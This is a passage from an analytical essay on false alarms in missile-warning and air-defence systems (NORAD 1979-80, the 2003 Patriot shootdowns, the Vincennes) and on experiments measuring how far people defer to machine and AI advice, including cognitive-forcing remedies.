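Curveball's story took four years to be discredited, but missile-warning staff have only minutes to catch an error. Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee and described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile.

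Infrared satellites and radars tend to go wrong for different reasons. Natural events in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but they don't produce a missile track on radar. In October 1979 a radar in the north-western United States reported a missile launch after detecting an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Such an object has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. But waiting for both sensors takes time, because radars would detect a missile only some minutes into its flight. A missile from the Soviet Union would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

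Hart and Goldwater call this arrangement, known as dual phenomenology, a design feature and a cross-check for ambiguous data. People sometimes describe it as a rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm a warning, but Hart and Goldwater don't mention any rule against acting on one sensor. In 1980, US forces took their first precautions while no sensor was reporting an attack.

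On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning centre, indicated a mass attack. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional audit office, someone had inadvertently fed a test scenario into the live system. Hart and Goldwater give the same cause, but neither they nor GAO explain which sensors contradicted the alarm. Test data should look like a real attack, so the pattern on the screen probably did little to reveal the error, and the obvious check would have been to compare it with the sensor data. NORAD afterwards spent $16 million on a separate test site.

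The next year's alarms are much better documented. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, where nobody saw any sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Soon the Pentagon's command centre received warnings too. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

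Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The sensors themselves were reporting nothing, the supposed launches followed no sensible order, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD constantly tested the line to the other posts by sending a message formatted like a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, and NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending.

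Strategic Air Command could tell the warning was false because the satellites and one type of radar also sent it data directly, bypassing the faulty chip. This second route used the same sensors, so it could not have caught a satellite error such as mistaking a fire for a launch, but it was independent of the chip, where the error occurred. The screens fed through NORAD were not independent of one another, and they disagreed partly by luck. If the chip had put the same number into every message, each command post would have seemed to confirm the others.

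Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Until then, the duty officer's instructions had been to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. New instructions required him, in most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's version first. This is the closest thing to a corroboration rule in Hart and Goldwater's report, but it required two routes for the data rather than two kinds of sensor.

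The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to launching a nuclear war, because people had recognised the error. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from destruction on the ground, and the crew can switch them off again. More senior people had to make several further decisions before anyone could send the bombers to attack. The procedure therefore allowed reversible steps on weak evidence and kept the irreversible ones for later. It was also risky, since an opponent who saw American aircraft getting ready might have thought an attack was coming.

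Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had been good at recognising stray data, could have recognised a real attack that came straight after it. Staff who have just dismissed one warning may be slower to believe the next, and they may be busy looking for the fault.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to tell his superiors that a computerised system had reported an American launch. He correctly believed that the alarm was false. By his own later account, radar operators had told him that they saw no missiles. That would make it another case in which a separate sensor contradicted the first, but the story depends largely on Petrov's memory, so it is hard to say how much the radar influenced him. It is also weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests, because one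 officer's correct decision doesn't show how often others in his position would have been right.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles against incoming missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

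The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the aircraft's shootdown by a US Patriot battery. Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. One of the signs the software used to identify a hostile missile was the lack of a reply to an identification query, so a crew member who took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol on the screen would have been counting the same evidence twice.

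The lack of a reply was also ambiguous, because a missile sends none and neither does an aircraft whose transponder (the device that sends the reply) has failed. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground staff had checked the encrypted reply before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. However, there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any signal during the mission.

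The Patriot crew had few other ways to check. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power might not have answered that signal either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

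US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found that the crew had followed existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes.

Eleven days later, two Patriot batteries and a command centre made the same mistake about a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on Central Command's summary. One battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reached the same conclusion, whether independently or not. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they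 were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This is probably the clearest case of misleading agreement in these records. The second battery was a separate sensor in a different place, and it detected a real object. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and the same kind of system to interpret its data, so they could easily share an error. The summary doesn't explain why the operators were fooled, or whether the second crew knew of the first report when it made its judgement. Either copying or a shared weakness would have produced the same false agreement.

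The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortfalls in Patriot's overall performance. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, surveillance aircraft and Navy ships did not share their tracks in the way planners tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation and its crews' trust in the software suited a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

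The share of Patriot engagements that were mistakes depended heavily on how rare real threats were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If we treat each sortie as one chance for a mistake, a "missile" label would be more likely right than wrong only if a missile was more than 4,500 times as likely as an aircraft to receive it. By these figures the batteries exceeded that threshold, shooting down an aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000. Yet 2 of the 11 objects they engaged, or 18%, were friendly. The same software and habits might have produced a far lower share of wrong engagements in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles.

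The board nevertheless considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the incoming missiles did any damage. It recommended more operator control, along with better displays, software and training. More control would help only if operators had information to base their decisions on. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person confirmed the engagement. They blame training that favoured drills over judgement. Their explanation is persuasive, but even a well-trained, sceptical operator in the battery that shot down the Tornado would have lacked a wider air picture and had only one minute to get it.

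Misidentification also happened in the other direction. A US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had taken for an enemy missile site.

### The Vincennes and the data its crew misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks and guides missiles. The crew had good reasons to fear an attack before they looked at the screen, because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used.

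Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) set out findings that the defence secretary approved that August, with changes by senior officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those findings with the first official account, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given soon after the attack.

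| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misinterpreted what Aegis showed about altitude, speed and bearing. They believed that a climbing airliner was descending on them at a fighter's speed. The system's data were right and the crew was wrong, so a simple rule to trust humans over machines would have made no difference.

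Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The climb agrees with Fogarty's findings, but the identification seems overstated. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reports that the consoles showed a "Mode III" signal from the plane, which both military and civilian aircraft use. None showed the military "Mode II" signal, although crew members remembered it differently. The data were therefore consistent with an airliner and did not support the belief that the plane was a fighter, but they did not establish that it was civilian. Kahn and colleagues themselves explain that an Aegis operator can assign a track's identity by hand, based on its position, speed, signals and emissions.

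Fogarty's findings, as reported, describe a crew that misread the data, not one that read it correctly and rejected it. Kahn and colleagues present the case as a bias against the automation. It would be an extreme example of such algorithm aversion if Aegis had labelled the plane civilian and the crew had ignored the label. The misreading could have been caught without a second source, because anyone who had looked at the altitude again over a few seconds would have seen it rising.

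The crew did look for outside evidence by calling the plane four times on the military emergency frequency and three times on the civilian one, and they took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner's crew would have been most likely to respond. As with the Tornado, silence was weak evidence of hostility, because a friendly or harmless aircraft could easily have been silent too. An airline crew that wasn't listening to the two emergency frequencies would have missed all seven calls, so the unanswered calls did not count as seven separate pieces of evidence.

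Recorded data eventually showed errors in the crew's memories and the Pentagon's first account. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would change its displays of approaching targets and give Aegis operators psychological tests. No officer or sailor faced discipline.

### How often such errors happen

Inquiries are good at establishing what caused an error. NORAD reproduced the fault behind the first 1980 alarm, and investigators then traced it to one chip. The British board could conclude that a working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's loss, because it knew how the Patriot software treated a reply. Conclusions about what people were thinking are less certain. The CIA officials involved with Curveball gave conflicting accounts of who had warned whom, and everyone who examined the warnings afterwards knew that he had lied. That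 knowledge makes a note about his hangover look more important than it did at the time, alongside notes about difficult informants who were telling the truth.

We can learn much less from inquiries about how often errors occur, because inquiries usually start with a failure. No commission counted the single-source reports that proved correct, so we can't tell how much good intelligence would have been delayed by strictly requiring corroboration. We also don't know how often a second Patriot battery correctly confirmed a missile. Laboratory studies of how far people defer to machines at least include cases in which the machine was right.

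Near misses are easy to overlook too. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 and nearly hit a second with another missile. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the aircraft that was lost. The television station CBS-11 (2004) reported that Patriot produced hundreds of false missile tracks in the Iraq war, which the Army's published account of Patriot's performance left out. If so, the two Patriot shootdowns were a small fraction of the system's errors, and crews or circumstances stopped the rest from killing anyone. CBS-11's figures need some caution, because it also reported that both aircraft had appeared to the system as ballistic missiles, whereas the British board found that the Tornado had appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

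Hart and Goldwater are a useful exception because they counted alarms that came to nothing. From January 1979 to June 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about one threat evaluation every four days. Only four of the 147 led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none led to the level that would have brought in the president. Checking stopped nearly all of these alarms at the first stage. But the senators counted conferences, not faults, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of how often its equipment sent out false data. Its spokesmen thought it might be two or three times a year.

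## Experiments on how far people defer to machine advice

An experimenter can decide in advance how often the machine will be wrong, which a board of inquiry cannot do. The usual method goes back to a flight-simulator experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment.

Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no alert for six, and for the other six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments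 were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They responded correctly to about 83 of the 88 events on which the aid was right and fewer than 6 of the 12 on which it was wrong. The aid alone would have scored 88, so having a person make the final decision improved the score by less than one event in 100.

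French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a small 1992 NASA study in which an electronic checklist suggested that flight crews shut down one engine, although the instruments showed worse damage in the other. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of the crews using paper. Recordings showed that crews with the electronic checklist tended to discuss much less information before deciding.

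### Identifying aircraft against the clock

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) applied the method to a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured.

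In eight of the nine conditions, the participant received advice after answering and could then keep the first answer or switch. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and the advice was either right or wrong. In the ninth condition, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

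Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their score on an index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts switching in 20% of rounds at the bottom of the index, 25% at the peak and 16% at the top. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who have learned enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet recognise its limits.

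The evidence for the fall at the highest scores is weaker than it looks. The published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest actual score, 0.86, the same equation gives about 19%. The unadjusted averages did fall among the top quarter of participants, so the fall may well be real, but it is small and depends on relatively few people.

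The curve measures reliance on AI rather than automation bias, because it counts both switches that correct an error after good advice and switches that abandon a correct answer after bad advice. A further analysis separated the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to follow its advice, even if it barely changes how often they do.

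Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this job. But participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would get 50%. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice, which isn't true of a competent operator.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the answer against a guide to the aircraft.

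| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted estimate of following wrong advice, when advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the analysis includes too many rounds for that. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, we should expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

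The adjusted estimates are more useful than the raw figures because they measure how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. They come from 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. They are about twice as high as the raw figures because they exclude the rounds with correct advice. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is probably real, though the data include only 20 cadet errors.

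The overall switching rates are harder to reconcile, because the tables give 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. Including the rounds without advice would lower the tables' rates by only a ninth. Counting only switches in one direction, such as those after wrong advice, and dividing by all rounds could roughly halve them. But Kahn and colleagues don't say they did this, and their published figures aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. In both sets of figures, cadets switched around 40% less often than civilians.

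The researchers credit military education and exposure to AI for the difference between cadets and civilians, but acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. Their regression gives little support to the AI explanation. The cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians, but once the regression controlled for group, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, but controlling for practice scores did not remove the difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice.

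Other differences are harder to adjust for. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets volunteered after their course director emailed them offering a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter, and they may be right, but a new civilian sample would be more convincing.

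Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. It is sensible to trust software more because it has passed tests, provided that the tests took place and resembled the job at hand.

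The experiment did not use a chatbot, although Defense One (2026) summarised the result as cadets being less likely to trust a mistaken one. Participants read one line stating that an adviser had identified the plane as friendly or enemy. They couldn't ask the adviser anything, and it gave no reasons that might have persuaded them or exposed its mistake.

### Choosing drone targets on a robot's advice

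In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

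The participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The machine's appearance made little difference. People still reversed themselves 65% of the time when it was a plain device that displayed its answer in a text box.

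These percentages aren't directly comparable with the aircraft results, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the aircraft experiment, random advice would have disagreed with the participant about half the time. If nearly all switches followed disagreement, the 23% rate in Horowitz and Kahn's sample would mean that people switched in roughly 46% of disagreements, and the cadets' 14% would mean about 28%.

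The rest of the difference probably depends largely on whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants relied on a fading memory, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to an adviser that seems better placed to judge is not foolish, though this one had warned them that it could be wrong and had shown no record of success. Skitka's students had less reason to defer, because the correct reading was in front of them.

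Participants also treated the robot's random replies as corroboration. When the robot happened to agree, those who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. An operator who has already made up his mind could gain the same false confidence from software that is no better than chance, and a study that counts only changed answers would not detect this problem.

None of the participants were soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real target identification. But it gives some idea of what happens when a person must approve a target after the evidence is no longer on the screen.

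### Whether rejecting good advice is the bigger problem

Overriding a machine can be a serious mistake. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

The West Point figures for cadets are 44% for aversion and 4% for automation bias, but this comparison depends on an odd definition of aversion. Kahn and colleagues count a round as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

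The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, they were already right in about 200 of these. Subtracting those from the 229 cases of "aversion" leaves about 30 in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, compared with 20 in which a cadet followed wrong advice. The same calculation for civilians gives about 300 cases of the first kind, compared with 143 errors from following the AI.

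On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the correct corrections and civilians about four-fifths, which would contradict the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. First answers in the real rounds were probably worse, which would mean more rejected corrections. Still, the published figures don't establish that aversion is ten times as common as automation bias among cadets. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

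These refusals are also hard to call a mistake because the advice was worthless. It was right only half the time on a two-way question, so its likelihood ratio was 1. A cadet who could identify 77% of the aircraft without help would have done best to ignore it. The participants couldn't know that, but the experiment rated people who never changed their minds as the best at avoiding automation bias.

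*Black Box Warfare* provides stronger evidence of aversion. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. In two experiments, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's output reduced the aversion. The study used a far larger military sample than West Point's and a much more realistic tool, so it should carry considerable weight against the claim that soldiers simply approve the AI's recommendations.

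However, officers may refuse a strike for several reasons. An officer may accept that the software has correctly identified an enemy fighter and still refuse because a family is in the house. That is a judgement about proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive). To call the refusal algorithm aversion, we would need to know that the officer would have accepted the same advice from a human analyst.

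Research on attitudes also finds caution among officers. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to see which ones affect people's answers. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). In an earlier Modern War Institute article, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) described the method, which varied nine attributes of the technology, and reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power.

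These answers show what officers think they would trust, which may differ from what they do with seven seconds left. The West Point cadets were more doubtful than civilians that AI is more accurate than people. But in the regression, general attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

Even real accidents can be hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of aversion, but French and Lindsay cite it as an example of automation bias.

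If aversion turns out to be the larger problem, that would weaken the case for general warnings about AI more than the case for corroboration. An officer who doubts a correct detection has good reason to change his mind when an independent source supports it. But a rule that permits action only after corroboration could give a reluctant officer one more reason to do nothing.

### Why better machines may get less checking

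Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely finds anything, so people check less and miss more of the errors that remain. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that people place more trust in more accurate machines.

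A more accurate system can still be safer, even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system mislabels 100 objects in 1,000 and its operators catch 80 of the errors, while a better one mislabels 10 and its operators catch 3. The operators of the better system miss 7 errors instead of 20. Even if they caught none, they would miss only 10.

The danger is that operators will keep the same habits when conditions change. If an enemy learns to build decoys that fool the better system 100 times in 1,000, operators who still catch only 30% of its errors will miss 70. They would then be much worse off than the staff with the mediocre machine, and they might not notice for some time because they have stopped making the checks that would reveal the problem.

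Skitka's results suggest that knowing a machine is fallible is not enough to stop people from deferring to it. The students who had the aid guessed that it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The correlations in her table show that students who reported more failures by the aid made fewer errors, although her text states the opposite. Cause and effect could run in either direction, because a student who looks at the gauges will both notice more failures and make fewer errors.

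The aircraft and drone experiments may underestimate how often people would follow a real system when it is wrong, because the machines in these experiments were wrong about half the time. Participants received no feedback after practice, but in the easier aircraft rounds an attentive person could have noticed that the advice was poor. Users of a detector that is right 19 times out of 20 would have much less reason to stay alert.

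Language models could produce the same pattern because they are often right about routine matters. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people using a language model were better at spotting fraudulent emails and ranking passwords by strength. On harder tasks, such as matching defences to complex threats, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions, and their answers were less reliable. An intelligence analyst who has seen a model produce a hundred good translations might come to trust its judgement of an adversary's intentions, even though that requires a different skill.

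PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports experiments in which people solved logic puzzles with an AI assistant. Those with more general trust in technology followed its faulty answers more often, while people who enjoy thinking hard rejected them more often. In one experiment with 485 participants, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit generally reduced accuracy, but reliance on the assistant remained strong. The experiments did not test intelligence analysts or military officers, who seldom have a known answer to check their work against and may not learn for months, if ever, that they followed a bad draft.

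### Missed alarms, long use and teams

The low error rate at West Point covers only errors of commission. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no alert. Skitka's aided students made many of these errors of omission, and that result may matter more for a staff that waits for software to mark targets.

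The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Skitka's eight simulated flights lasted a little over an hour in total. People who use a system daily for months might learn where it fails or stop checking for errors.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a person. The advisers helped with tasks such as validating targets and analysing threats. At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with the human.

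The robot was about as influential as the person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again. Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering the question. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so we can't tell from the study whether three months together made cadets better or worse at catching the adviser's mistakes.

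Targeting is usually the work of a team, so it matters whether a second person catches what the first one missed. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, using the same kind of simulator and a similarly fallible aid. The second student in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring the instruments and also had some multiplication problems to do. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

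## Experiments on procedures that make people check

Skitka's students could see the correct readings and still obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two ways this can happen. In weak automation bias, people never consult easily available evidence that contradicts the machine. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A procedure that makes people check the evidence should help with the weak form but may do little about the strong one.

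Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explaining a machine's advice often fails to improve decisions, and that getting people to put effort into checking is more promising. Eleven of the experiments came from healthcare and five from national security. Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how armed forces use these systems, so most remedies have been tested on doctors and people recruited online. Researchers have also tested intelligence analysts, but mainly on methods that predate today's AI.

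### Answering before the machine does

One remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Harvard researchers compared this with two other ways to discourage people from quickly accepting the AI's answer, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave correct advice three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, click a button to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

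| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forced step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions on which the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The forced steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw the AI's suggestions did far better still on the same questions.

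Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because the forced steps also made people reject more good advice. The five-point loss from rejecting good advice could be due to chance. If it is real, and people behaved the same way with a better machine, the forced steps would raise accuracy only where the machine was wrong more than about one time in five. For most detectors, then, the case for forced steps depends on whether wrongly accepting advice does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. That will often be true for a strike near civilians, and less often for a warning of incoming missiles.

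The three forced steps did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer writing down an answer to waiting 30 seconds. But a click takes a second, while the wait would use up much of the 72 seconds that a busy targeting cell might have for each decision.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice has side effects too. Romeo and Conti describe a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, in which seeing the advice first improved accuracy but also made readers more likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. When readers judged first, some held too firmly to their own answer after the AI disagreed, and others trusted it too much in later cases because it had agreed with them. Cao and colleagues found that giving people less time after they saw the advice increased its influence, while giving them more time with the case beforehand led them to rely on their own judgement.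 The effect varied by task, but it suggests that an operator with one minute should spend most of it studying the picture before the AI's label appears.

Forcing people to check doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The Harvard participants who gained most were also those already inclined to reason things through, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. These interventions may therefore be least effective for the people most likely to defer to AI.

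Participants' ratings give only weak evidence that professionals would object to the forced steps. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the simple designs 3.78 out of 5 and the forced ones 3.62, a difference that could easily be chance. They did find the forced designs more complex. Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the forced steps, and Romeo and Conti write that they preferred the simpler designs, but both claims go further than these ratings support.

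### Explanations, confidence and links

An explanation gives people something to check, but also another reason to agree. In one of the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the areas that had influenced the software. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the software was right. When the software was wrong, they tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A yellow box around a vehicle might draw an analyst's attention in the same way.

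*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and that their deference isn't just a fixed flaw in human thinking. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of its five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

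People have understandable reasons to skip laborious checks. Suppose software marks 500 objects, one in 100 of the marks is wrong, and each check takes two minutes. An analyst who checked everything would spend almost 17 hours finding five errors, and a skipped check would miss an error only one time in 100. Most of the harm from errors also falls on people near the target rather than on the analyst who has to do the checking.

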